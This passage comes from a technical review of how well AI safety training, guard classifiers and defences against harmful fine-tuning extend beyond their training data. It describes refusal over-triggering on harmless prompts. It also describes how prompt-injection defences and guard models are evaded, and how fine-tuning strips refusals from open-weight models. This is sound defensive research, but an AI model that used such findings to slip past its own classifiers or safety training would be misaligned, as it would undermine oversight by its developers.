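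Safe Unlearning made even stock openings rare, but only in harmful answers. The probability that Llama would begin its reply to one held-out harmful request with "Here" fell from 0.230 to less than one in a billion. For a question about business etiquette in Japan, it barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.928. Evidently, the model could still use this opening but no longer tended to use it when complying with a harmful request.

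Safe Unlearning suppressed more than the opening words of harmful answers. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. Llama's perplexity on prepared harmful answers to the held-out requests rose from 1.7 to about 590,000 after Safe Unlearning, but stayed at 1.7 after refusal training.

This spread is much wider than in Kim and colleagues' experiment on invented authors, perhaps because the facts about an author have little in common that a model could suppress. Answers to harmful requests are all harmful, and the model already represents harmfulness. This kind of spread would help with classified facts only where the model treats them as harmful. Instructions for building a weapon probably qualify, but a figure from a table of material properties may not.

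The models also probably did not lose much knowledge. Zhang and colleagues asked 100 harmless questions that drew on related facts, such as how a city's water supply works, and Llama gave detailed, useful answers to 97 per cent of them and Mistral to 99 per cent. This is a good result for permitted requests that are close to forbidden ones, but it suggests that the models still contained many of the components of a harmful answer. Nobody asked these models the kind of indirect questions that SUITE uses.

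Later work on the insides of models supports the idea of a shared signal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that one mechanism produces harmful replies of every type. The experimenters prune a model (delete selected weights) using requests from one harm category, then test it on a second category. Before pruning, they remove every request that also belongs to the second category and check the rest by hand, which makes the test stricter than a random split.

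Each category seems to have a signal of its own as well. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) starts with directions in the model's activations that mark harm, one for harm in general (g) and one for each category (v_c). Subtracting the part of v_c that lies along g leaves what it calls the category residual:

$$r_c = v_c - \frac{v_c \cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g$$

Adding the residual r_c to the activations could make a model refuse, though the size of the effect varied among the three models tested. The general signal is therefore not all that matters, and a restriction trained on some categories could miss part of what marks another. The two signals also interact, since a residual that did not overlap with general harm at one layer could strengthen the general signal at later layers.

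A model can also score well on held-out harmful requests without learning anything about harm. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained models to give a fixed refusal to harmful prompts, and separately to give a fixed reply unrelated to safety. Within about 100 steps, both replies appeared almost word for word on harmful prompts the models hadn't seen, and the unrelated reply spread as easily as the refusal. A model that gave one reply to every input would also pass, which is why the harmless column in the table above matters. Safe Unlearning, one of the best methods at blocking Llama's harmful replies, made Llama refuse 29.6 per cent of 250 harmless questions written to resemble harmful ones.

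### Categories, wordings and new prompts

Safety fine-tuning is less effective against kinds of harm that are rare in the training data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sorted training and test prompts into harm categories and trained three models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer a safe reply to a harmful one. In categories that made up at least 5 per cent of the training prompts, 16.5 per cent of replies were harmful, compared with 29.7 per cent in rarer categories. For example, physical harm made up 12.2 per cent of the training prompts, and 8.3 per cent of replies in that category were harmful. Economic harm made up 3.4 per cent of the prompts, and 32.6 per cent of replies were harmful.

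Some of this difference may come from the categories themselves, because a request for help with a financial scheme can look more innocent than one for help with violence. Training in stages lowered the two rates considerably, to 4.4 and 7.5 per cent, but replies in the rare categories were still about 1.7 times as likely to be harmful, compared with 1.8 times before.

Zhang and colleagues found similarly uneven results when they tested Llama after Safe Unlearning on 240 questions from 16 other risk categories, using an automated attack. The failures mostly involved subtle harms, such as biased ways of sorting people's profiles, or requests whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. The method also worked less well on harmful material that can take many forms. There are many ways to write a persuasive article denying a genocide, so suppressing a few examples leaves most of them available.

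More varied proxy data helps safety training extend to new requests. *SafeSwitch* (2025) adds a component that makes a model refuse when its internal activations indicate danger. When trained on one safety benchmark and tested on another, the component still made the model safer than the original. Training on SORRY-Bench transferred better than training on TrustLLM, probably because SORRY-Bench has a wider variety of harmful requests. Training on both worked best.

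Classifiers that screen a model's input or output, often called guard models, show similar gaps. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested a range of them against the written policies of real platforms. Under Instagram's policies, their average F1 score (where 1 means no misses and no false alarms) was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Attempts to evade the guards also succeeded more often in the less severe categories, which the guards' training data may cover less well.

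Rewording a response can reverse a guard model's safety judgement even when the average score barely changes. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) paraphrased a standard refusal and used Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, to score each version for safety. The original averaged 0.999 out of 1 and "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" averaged 0.981, but on at least one prompt their scores differed by 0.96. The paraphrases that the paper describes as refusals all mean roughly the same thing, so a guard that scored responses by their meaning would have given them similar scores.

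The largest losses came with prompts from outside the public benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models' accuracy on public and newly written prompts. Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8 to 24.1 per cent. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy but lost 57.2 points, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5. Some guards may have trained on the public test questions, which would inflate their scores. The new prompts may also have been harder, although that wouldn't explain why the guards' losses differed so much. Either way, a guard's score on public prompts is a poor predictor of how it will handle new ones.

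### Surface cues in trained defences

Defences against prompt injection provide the most detailed evidence of shortcuts. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page so that a model reading it will obey them. Developers defend against this by fine-tuning models on labelled examples of attacks and harmless inputs. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used only harmless inputs to test whether such defences had learned to detect malicious intent or just features shared by attacks in the training data.

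The first test put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. Attacks usually come late in a prompt, so a model that had learned to identify them by position would refuse the second question. The table shows how often the models refused each question when both came from MMLU. StruQ and SecAlign are fine-tuned defences.

| Model and defence | First question refused (%) | Second question refused (%) |
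|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, none | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3, StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, none | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

This is strong evidence that position matters, though these defences are meant to do something close to ignoring later instructions. To obey the user's first instruction and ignore a planted second one, a model needs some rule about which text counts as an instruction. The rule these models learned also excludes legitimate questions.

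The second test concerned words common in attacks, such as "override". Li and colleagues claim that inserting one such word increases false refusals by up to 50 per cent. Their figures for five stand-alone guards don't support an effect of that size.

| Guard | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged (%) | Prompts with trigger words flagged (%) | Same prompts, trigger words removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
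| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

The claimed effect comes from comparing the first two columns, but those columns use different prompts. The last two columns use the same prompts with and without the trigger words, so they isolate the effect of the words. In that comparison, the effect ranges from about 1 point for Deepset to 30 for ProtectAIv2. LakeraGuard still flagged nearly half of the prompts without the trigger words, so it must have been responding to something else in those prompts.

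The third test was meant to show that defended models do worse on topics missing from the defence data, but it probably gives little separate evidence of this. For example, Mistral's average accuracy on three exams in science, general knowledge and mathematics fell from 23.3 to 10.1 per cent with SecAlign. However, five of the six averages match those from the two-question prompts, so the drop probably reflects the question's position again. Position does not explain every loss in accuracy, because Mistral's accuracy on the first MMLU question fell from 45.5 to about 30 per cent with either defence, even though it hardly ever refused.

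A shortcut can cause a model both to reject harmless inputs and to miss harmful ones. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the data used to train guards that judge a model's replies. In one dataset, WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "unharmful". In another, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful". A guard can therefore learn to treat a reply as safe because it is worded like a refusal, whatever else it contains. On the paper's measure of sensitivity to such wording, one guard scored 37.7 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent in a control test. The dataset for another guard, Aegis2, adds 5,200 safe replies that offer alternatives or explain the harm, which makes refusal wording a less reliable cue.

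In refusal training too, harmless examples that share the cue can weaken a shortcut. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces false refusals to harmless parts of harmful training prompts, such as "inject" and "drop", which are ordinary terms in database work. Its method extracts these parts and builds harmless training requests around them, which reduced false refusals with far fewer harmless examples than general-purpose data would need. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) proposes a test for such errors that uses 2,000 harmless prompts and five paraphrases of each to check whether a model accepts one wording but refuses another.

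These fixes only partly help a developer who has no access to the forbidden domain. The developer can find misleading words in the proxy and write harmless sentences that contain them, which should reduce false refusals. Writing forbidden requests that lack those words is much harder, because the developer would need to know how else people might ask.

### Reasoning over written rules

A written policy can describe a whole category in a sentence, without giving an example. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI describe a way to train a model to use one. It has four main steps:

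1. A model receives a request together with the relevant part of the safety policy, and writes out its reasoning before it replies.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results and discards the poor ones.
3. The developer fine-tunes the target model on the requests, reasoning and replies, but leaves the policy text out of the prompt. The target model therefore has to learn the rules well enough to recall them.
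4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the target model for replies that a judge with access to the policy rates highly.

Guan and colleagues report that a model trained only on ordinary English requests also did well on harmful requests in other languages and in encoded text. The 2023 hypothesis predicts that refusal training will leave gaps of this sort. The result suggests that a model which first works out what a request means can apply the same rule to many forms of it. However, translating or encoding a request doesn't change its subject, so the policy still covered every test question. The test couldn't show how the model would respond to a kind of harm that the policy's writers hadn't thought of.

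*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) tried a similar idea on a smaller scale. It argues that refusal training fails on unfamiliar attacks because the training doesn't draw out safety knowledge the model already has. Picking the best of several sampled replies made the paper's models substantially safer, so they could often produce a safe reply even when their first was unsafe. Adding relevant guidelines further lowered the success of one unfamiliar attack. But the method, which used only supervised fine-tuning, still did worse than leading alternatives on some attacks.

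Comparing rules with examples fairly is difficult because the models usually differ in other ways. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, shows how to isolate the effect of the training method. It compares refusal training, in which the model learns to decide from the request alone whether to refuse, with a method based on whether the model's output is safe. In one pair of models, the architecture, the amount of safety training and the remaining data were the same. A second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, was more realistic but differed in many respects. The two comparisons gave broadly similar results, which makes it more likely that the training method explains them.

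Another test is to change the rules after training. A model may have memorised the categories in its training policy, and if so, it won't adapt to a new one. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that developers usually train and test guards under a single policy. It instead trains a guard under one of five policies for harmful images and tests it under others that define harm differently. This resembles the situation of a developer who expects new rules but can't yet collect examples of what they will forbid.

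### Classifiers built from a constitution

In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues train separate classifiers on data generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and allow. A language model turns each entry into many synthetic requests and replies, which the researchers vary by translating them, rewording them and imitating known ways of evading safeguards. One classifier screens requests, and another screens the reply as the guarded model writes it, so it can stop the reply partway through.

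On 10,000 synthetic attacks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent, while refusals of ordinary user requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Because another model wrote the test attacks, Sharma and colleagues also recruited people to attack an earlier prototype. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a single approach that worked on all ten forbidden questions, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In a public trial of a revised version in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels.

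A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges each reply together with the conversation that led to it, since a reply can look harmless on its own. A classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The developers report that the system refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic.

This approach can cover facts that its training text omits, unlike unlearning with a synthetic textbook, because a classifier can block a question if it recognises the subject. Whoever writes the constitution therefore needs to know what forbidden conversations are about, but not the secrets themselves. The approach is weak against forbidden subjects that the writer can't describe or that look just like permitted ones.

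### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic had to build its nuclear classifier from a description of the forbidden domain. Staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) first spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then drew on this testing to write a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier.

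FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic based more than 300 synthetic test prompts on examples from the agency. The agency checked whether the classifier's scores agreed with the intended labels. Anthropic then refined its approach and repeated the process.

In the preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful, since missing 5.2 per cent of that share produces the overall error of 3.8 per cent. With 300 prompts, that means roughly 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 harmless ones, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent.

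The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of real traffic. After events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic says the classifier still performed well, but acknowledges that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that synthetic data captures poorly.

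The deployment reveals much less about misses. The miss rate is

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{harmful conversations not flagged}}{\text{all harmful conversations}}$$

Reviewing flagged conversations shows which flags were wrong, but not either of these quantities. Measuring them would require searching the unflagged traffic for harmful conversations, which are rare, and recognising them. In one useful check that Anthropic reports, its own testers sent deliberately worrying prompts without knowing the classifier was running, and the classifier caught them. Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts, and people whose job is to send worrying prompts may write more obviously than someone who wants to avoid notice.

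The synthetic test is also limited because what the agency could share shaped both the classifier and the test prompts. If a warning sign was too sensitive to include in the list, the classifier wouldn't have learned it, and the test prompts probably wouldn't have contained it either. The classifier could therefore have a detection rate of 94.8 per cent on the test and still miss every conversation with such a sign. The NNSA could look for these gaps by running classified prompts through the classifier in a secure environment, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention such a test.

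Outside experts have also questioned whether weapons design should be the main concern. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) argue that a non-state group might be able to build a crude device using public information, and that its main obstacle would be getting the nuclear material. They therefore consider the security of nuclear materials and facilities the most urgent issue, including the risk of sabotage at a power plant. They don't discuss the classifier, and their work grew out of workshops funded by the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic co-founded.

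The experts consulted worried most that a model could combine large amounts of public information about a facility, for example from regulatory applications and legal proceedings. Some doubted that the newest models add much, since older tools can also sift through large amounts of data. If the worry is justified, a classifier for conversations about weapons development covers only part of the nuclear risk, because someone could ask a series of questions about a plant, each with a harmless public answer, and never mention a weapon.

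## Does resistance to harmful fine-tuning extend beyond the data used to build it?

Refusal training and classifiers protect a model only while the developer controls it, because someone who has the weights can run the model without the classifier and fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Resistance to harmful fine-tuning is meant to make that retraining impractical.

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for a defence against harmful fine-tuning. An attacker should need many training steps before the model becomes harmful, the model should keep its ordinary abilities, and other people should still be able to fine-tune it for harmless tasks. The defence should also hold against harmful examples that the developer didn't use to build it. A developer who has only a proxy for the forbidden data depends on this last condition, because the attacker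 may have the real data.

Let t(θ, A) be the number of steps of training on dataset A that it takes to make a model with weights θ harmful. An attacker can choose whichever dataset works fastest, so the model's resistance is

$$R(\theta) = \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} t(\theta, A)$$

where 𝒜 contains every dataset the attacker could obtain. The developer can directly raise t only for data they hold, and a single overlooked dataset is enough to keep R low.

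### Simulating the attacker

The usual recipe is to simulate harmful fine-tuning while building the defence and penalise the weights whenever it succeeds. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, do this for classifiers and for diffusion models, a common type of image generator. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Copy the current model and choose a way in which an attacker might fine-tune it.
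2. Train the copy on examples from the restricted domain for a number of rounds, such as 50.
3. After each round, measure how well the copy does on other examples from that domain.
4. Change the original weights so that copies trained in this way would do worse.
5. Train the original on ordinary data to restore its permitted abilities.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A,\;\phi \sim \Phi}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\phi(f_\theta)(x)\big) + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_S}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

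Here f_θ is the model, φ is a simulated fine-tuning procedure drawn from a set Φ, D_A is the restricted data, D_S is the ordinary data, and μ sets the balance between the two goals. The first term raises the loss that the model would have after an attack, whereas gradient ascent raises the loss it has now. Deng and colleagues replace the usual loss functions in this term, because reversing them makes training unstable, with ones whose gradients shrink as the model gets worse at the restricted task.

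Deng and colleagues report that fine-tuning a protected model for a restricted task takes about as much effort as training a new model from scratch, or more. This held across seven restricted domains and when they varied the fine-tuning method, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. These variations all concern how the attacker trains. The defence is built by simulating attacks with data from the restricted domain itself, which Deng and colleagues assume the developer can collect. Their results therefore suggest that a defence can extend to unfamiliar training methods, but not that it extends to unfamiliar data.

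### Representation noising

Rosati and colleagues don't simulate attacks. They try to remove the information that harmful training would build on, using a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless text, and it preserves the model's abilities. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers, which training raises. The noise term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, so lowering it makes those activations less informative. Representation noising scrambles activations at every layer, whereas RMU does so at only one chosen layer. Each harmful answer in the training data is paired with a refusal of the same question, and the method leaves out the words the two share so that it doesn't scramble the question.

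Tests of the method used Llama-2-7B-chat and BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions and answers in 14 categories. A classifier scored the model's replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Under the strongest attack in the main comparison, the undefended model scored 0.73 and the defended model 0.12.

The defence also resisted attacks that used examples from five categories the developers had withheld when building it, including violent crime and breaches of privacy. At the highest attack strength, the undefended model scored between 0.74 and 0.80, and the defended model between 0.00 and 0.14. When the developers built the defence on a random sample of BeaverTails and attacked with unseen examples, the defended model scored 0.10.

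However, these categories have a lot in common. The questions come from one source, and a single small model, Alpaca-7B, wrote the harmful answers. A defence could cover a new category because it acts on the style that all the categories share. Rosati and colleagues point out that the withheld categories come from the same distribution as the others, and they ran further tests with data from elsewhere.

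In the first of these tests, they used toxic text from the DecodingTrust benchmark, in which the model continues an offensive passage. They built one defence on DecodingTrust and another on BeaverTails, then attacked both defences with each dataset. The scores measure how toxic the model's text is after attacks with DecodingTrust and how harmful its answers are after attacks with BeaverTails.

| Defence built on | Attack data | Weakest attack | Medium attack | Strongest attack |
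|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | BeaverTails | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| DecodingTrust | BeaverTails | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| No defence | DecodingTrust | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| DecodingTrust | DecodingTrust | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| BeaverTails | DecodingTrust | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The defence built on DecodingTrust stopped the weakest attack that used BeaverTails, but gave much less protection against the strongest. The defence built on BeaverTails gave almost no protection against attacks that used DecodingTrust. It made the weakest of these attacks more effective and slightly reduced the effect of the two stronger ones.

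Surprisingly, the DecodingTrust defence transferred better, although it used only 351 examples and the BeaverTails defence used 10,000. The two defences also weighted the terms of the loss very differently, so the difference in transfer may have little to do with the data. The method is also sensitive to the random seed. With one seed, the defence withstood three passes through the attack data at the highest attack strength in the table, while with another seed a single pass defeated it. The published scores come from one seed, so small differences between them mean little.

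The second test used HEX-PHI, a dataset much closer to BeaverTails. Its harmful questions are similar, but they have different sources and formatting and include a few new categories, such as malware. The model defended with BeaverTails scored 0.74 after an attack with 100 HEX-PHI examples, but only 0.06 after the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples. The harmful answers in the HEX-PHI attack came from a model fine-tuned on BeaverTails, so their style was probably familiar, and a modest change in the questions was apparently enough to defeat the defence.

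Rosati and colleagues then extended the defence with 230 other HEX-PHI examples, and the score after the attack fell to 0.01. They used a learning rate 15 times as high for this stage, which may account for some of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that the method can protect against HEX-PHI when the developer has samples of it. A developer who can't obtain samples of the forbidden domain couldn't extend the defence this way.

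The defence also affected harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. On a set of these questions, the share that the model answered in full fell from 88 to 71 per cent. Yet the restriction didn't extend to harmful training data from a new source.

### Why the protection stays local

A calculation like the earlier one for gradient ascent helps to explain this. An attacker who trains on dataset A moves the weights against the gradient g_A. For a small step of size η, the loss on A becomes

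$$L_A(\theta - \eta\,g_A) \approx L_A(\theta) - \eta\,\lVert g_A\rVert^2$$

A defence can slow the attacker by raising the starting loss L_A(θ) or by shrinking the gradient so that each step achieves less. It can also change how the gradient varies during the attack, which this formula leaves out. Representation noising changes the loss and gradient for the harmful texts used in its training. If A relies on activations that the noise term didn't change, its loss and gradient stay much the same, and the attack proceeds as it would on an undefended model.

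When Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten of the model's 32 layers while building the defence, it gave no protection, and even a weak attack produced a score of 0.73 instead of 0.08. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made hardly any difference. Early layers tend to deal with the wording and format of a text more than later layers do. If the defence depends on changes to the early layers, that might explain why questions from a new source could defeat it, while a new category of questions from the same source could not. As far as I know, no experiment has tested this explanation.

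The method also may not remove much information. Rosati and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's activations whether a text was harmful. With the settings used for the main results, the defence lowered the probes' average accuracy by only 0.003. Probes test whether the model represents harmfulness, not whether it can write a harmful answer, but the small drop suggests that the model kept much of what an attacker needs.

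### Blocking the surroundings of permitted data

Two methods for images address the case where the developer has no examples of what they want to block. One works outwards from the permitted data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, train a classifier to do well on one dataset and badly on everything else. The version that uses only permitted data has four steps:

1. Train an image generator on the permitted images, so that it can produce an image of any requested class.
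2. Retrain the generator to make its images less like the permitted ones, up to a set distance, while keeping the class recognisable. Repeat this for five distances.
3. At each distance, freeze different parts of the generator to make the images change in four different directions.
4. Train the classifier to be accurate on the permitted images and inaccurate on the generated ones, while pushing its internal features for the two groups apart.

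The last step uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = L_S - \min\left(\beta,\; \alpha\,L_A\,L_{\text{dis}}\right)$$

where L_S and L_A are the classifier's losses on the permitted and generated images, and L_dis grows with the distance between their features. The cap β stops training from pursuing failure on the generated images at the expense of everything else. When the developer has real examples of the target, these take the place of the generated images and the first three steps are unnecessary.

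The main tests used five collections of digit images, including handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers. The table shows the average relative fall in accuracy on the four collections the classifier was supposed to fail on.

| Permitted collection | Fall with real target images (%) | Fall with generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten) | 78.2 | 72.3 |
| USPS (scanned envelopes) | 80.2 | 82.6 |
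| SVHN (house numbers) | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| MNIST-M (handwritten, new backgrounds) | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| SYN-D (synthetic) | 81.6 | 61.1 |

For four of the five collections, the generated images worked about as well as real ones. The exception was the synthetic digits, where accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 60.4 per cent to 39.2 per cent with generated images and to 10.7 per cent with real ones. Accuracy on the permitted collection never fell by more than about 2.4 per cent in either version.

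This is a good result for a developer with no target data, but the method achieves it by blocking everything that differs from the permitted data, whether or not it is harmful. A language model restricted this way would fail on any harmless subject its developer had forgotten to include, which would make it far less useful as a general assistant. The forbidden domain in these tests was also unusual because it contained the same ten digits in another visual style. A classifier can block a style by learning what the permitted style looks like, but dangerous chemistry has no distinctive style that separates it from permitted chemistry.

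The tests also measured accuracy without retraining the model on the blocked images. Deng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few samples from the blocked domain restores good performance there. Non-transferable learning therefore restricts use of the model but gives little resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

### Images generated from a theme

*Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents EncoderLock, a method that starts from a description of what to block. It is designed for image encoders, the parts of vision models that turn pictures into lists of features. A company may offer an encoder as a service, and customers then train a small classifier on its output for their own purposes. EncoderLock is meant to make the features useless for a prohibited purpose, such as identifying military vehicles.

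There are versions for a developer with labelled images of the prohibited domain, with unlabelled images, and with only the name of a theme. The last, called zero-shot EncoderLock, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes descriptions of images that fit the theme.
2. A text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion, produces images from the descriptions.
3. An existing encoder measures how similar the images from different descriptions are. GPT-4 then rewrites descriptions that gave similar results. For example, "Antique Cannon" and "Futuristic Tank" both produced images dominated by a barrel, so it replaced them. This continues until the images are varied enough or stop becoming more varied.
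4. For each weight in the encoder, the method divides the size of the gradient on the generated images by its size on the permitted images. It selects the weights with the highest ratios, which matter a lot for the theme and little for permitted use.
5. It changes only those weights, so that the encoder gives less distinctive features to the generated images. It then repeats the last two steps.

The loss in the final step is

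$$\mathcal{L} = L_S + \log\left(1 + \alpha\,\frac{L_S}{L_T}\right)$$

L_S measures how poorly the encoder matches two altered copies of the same permitted image, and L_T measures the same for prohibited images. The overall loss falls as L_T rises, so training makes prohibited images harder to tell apart. The version with labels uses ordinary classification losses instead. In each round, it also trains a new classifier on the encoder's features and then changes the encoder to make that classifier fail, much as SOPHON simulates an attacker.

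Ding and colleagues built each version and then trained new classifiers on real photographs of military vehicles. The table shows how accurate those classifiers were with ResNet-18, a standard image model.

| What the developer had | Permitted images (%) | Military vehicles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 96.6 | 60.6 |
| Labelled photographs | 94.2 | 11.5 |
| Unlabelled photographs | 93.4 | 18.3 |
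| Only the theme | 92.9 | 23.7 |

With only the theme, the method lowered accuracy about three quarters as much as labelled photographs did. The rewriting in the third step accounted for about two fifths of the fall. GPT-4's first set of descriptions lowered accuracy only to 38.6 per cent, and descriptions written by people lowered it to 41.8. On a larger encoder from Facebook, accuracy after restriction was 21.6 per cent with labelled photographs, 18.2 with unlabelled ones and 29.3 with only the theme.

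Every version of EncoderLock harmed recognition of weapons more than recognition of ordinary vehicles or animals, although all three were permitted. Maps of which parts of a picture influenced the encoder suggest why. The original encoder relied on the gun barrel to recognise a tank, and EncoderLock reduced its reliance on barrels. Barrels also help to distinguish one firearm from another, so the restriction seems to have spread through a shared visual feature rather than to everything a person would call a vehicle.

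### Do the image results apply to language models?

Like the unlearning results with synthetic textbooks, EncoderLock's results suggest that a developer can generate useful substitute data from a theme. They also suggest that deliberately varying the data can improve coverage, which the unlearning experiments left in doubt. But Stable Diffusion could draw plausible military vehicles because photographs of them are common, which isn't true of a classified design.

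The results provide much less evidence about resistance. EncoderLock assumes that the attacker can't change the encoder and trains only a small classifier on its output, while someone with a language model's weights can change all of them. The tasks also differ, because naming the type of vehicle in a photograph requires choosing one of a few labels, whereas a harmful answer from a language model may combine many facts. An attacker can use training to supply any facts the model lacks. None of these papers reports the most relevant experiment, which would be to build a language model's defence using generated text and then attack it with the real material.

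### TamperBench

More recent tests of language models raise doubts about whether current defences provide much resistance to harmful fine-tuning in the first place. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of attack to 21 models with published weights. Some attacks involved harmful training data, others used only harmless data, and one changed the model's activations without altering its weights. An automated search tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when answers are compliant, specific and convincing. Configurations that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10 per cent didn't count, because a badly damaged model may comply with a request without being much help.

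Every model's harm score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already defended. One of these defences, TAR, works by simulating attacks. It lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12, but the model's accuracy on the knowledge test was about 18 per cent before any attack, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model. About 8 points of this loss came from answers in the wrong format. Another defence, CRL, preserved the model's knowledge, but its average harm score under malicious attacks was 0.85, the same as with no defence.

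Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences on three models, with similar results. Four of the defences ended within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The team then tuned two defences against a much weaker attack, which used few training steps and a small proportion of harmful data. In the best case, tuning lowered the harm score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, the harm score with the tuned defences was still at least 0.82.

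The tuned defences failed because the attack was stronger than the one they were built for, whatever data it used, so their failures don't necessarily show that they covered too little data. But this makes the encouraging results on held-out categories harder to rely on, because Rosati and colleagues tested a limited range of attacks and found stronger ones that defeated the method even on familiar data. TamperBench did not test representation noising. It also covered only defences that aim to preserve refusals, so it doesn't show how well a model resists retraining when it never learned the forbidden material, which the next section discusses.

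### Damage that starts outside the domain

An experiment on code suggests that when developers want to protect one subject, the most dangerous training data need not be about that subject. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for writing programs, on three harmful datasets of 300 examples each. Two contained harmful requests about code and the third contained general harmful requests, all with compliant answers. They then asked each fine-tuned model for malicious code.

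The general dataset weakened the model's refusals most on all three tests, and after training on it the model complied with between 91.6 and 98.5 per cent of the requests. One model and three small datasets can't establish a general rule, and the datasets may differ in more than their subject, for example in how fully their answers comply. But the experiment shows that harmful data needn't concern code to remove a model's refusals about code. The set 𝒜 in the formula at the start of this section therefore has to include data from outside the forbidden domain, which makes it much larger than a developer might assume.

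Damage may therefore spread across subjects more readily than protection does, probably because refusals in different subjects depend on something shared. In three models that had undergone harmful fine-tuning, Tian and colleagues could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly from the activations, yet the models complied with about 97 to 98 per cent of harmful requests in one test. Rosati and colleagues likewise found that attacks didn't increase the information about harmfulness in a model. Fine-tuning seems to break the connection between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, and examples from one subject can break that connection for others. By contrast, protection that works by scrambling harmful material has to reach each kind of material that an attacker might train on.

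Even training on harmless data can make a model somewhat less safe. In TamperBench, it raised harm scores with little loss of ability. Rosati and colleagues trained their defended model on five harmless datasets in turn and then attacked each version. For four of them the harm score stayed at 0.08 or below, but for the fifth, a collection of news texts, it rose to 0.27.

The evidence for each half of this comparison comes from different experiments, which is an important weakness. Tian and colleagues measured how far damage to refusals spreads, while the cross-dataset tests of representation noising measured how far protection against retraining spreads. A fair test would involve building a defence with data on one subject, attacking it with data on a second and measuring harm on a third, then repeating this for every combination of subjects.

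Tian and colleagues' own defence is also a partial counterexample. It applies when a company lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, so that the customer chooses the data but the company controls the training. The company adds two terms to the customer's loss:

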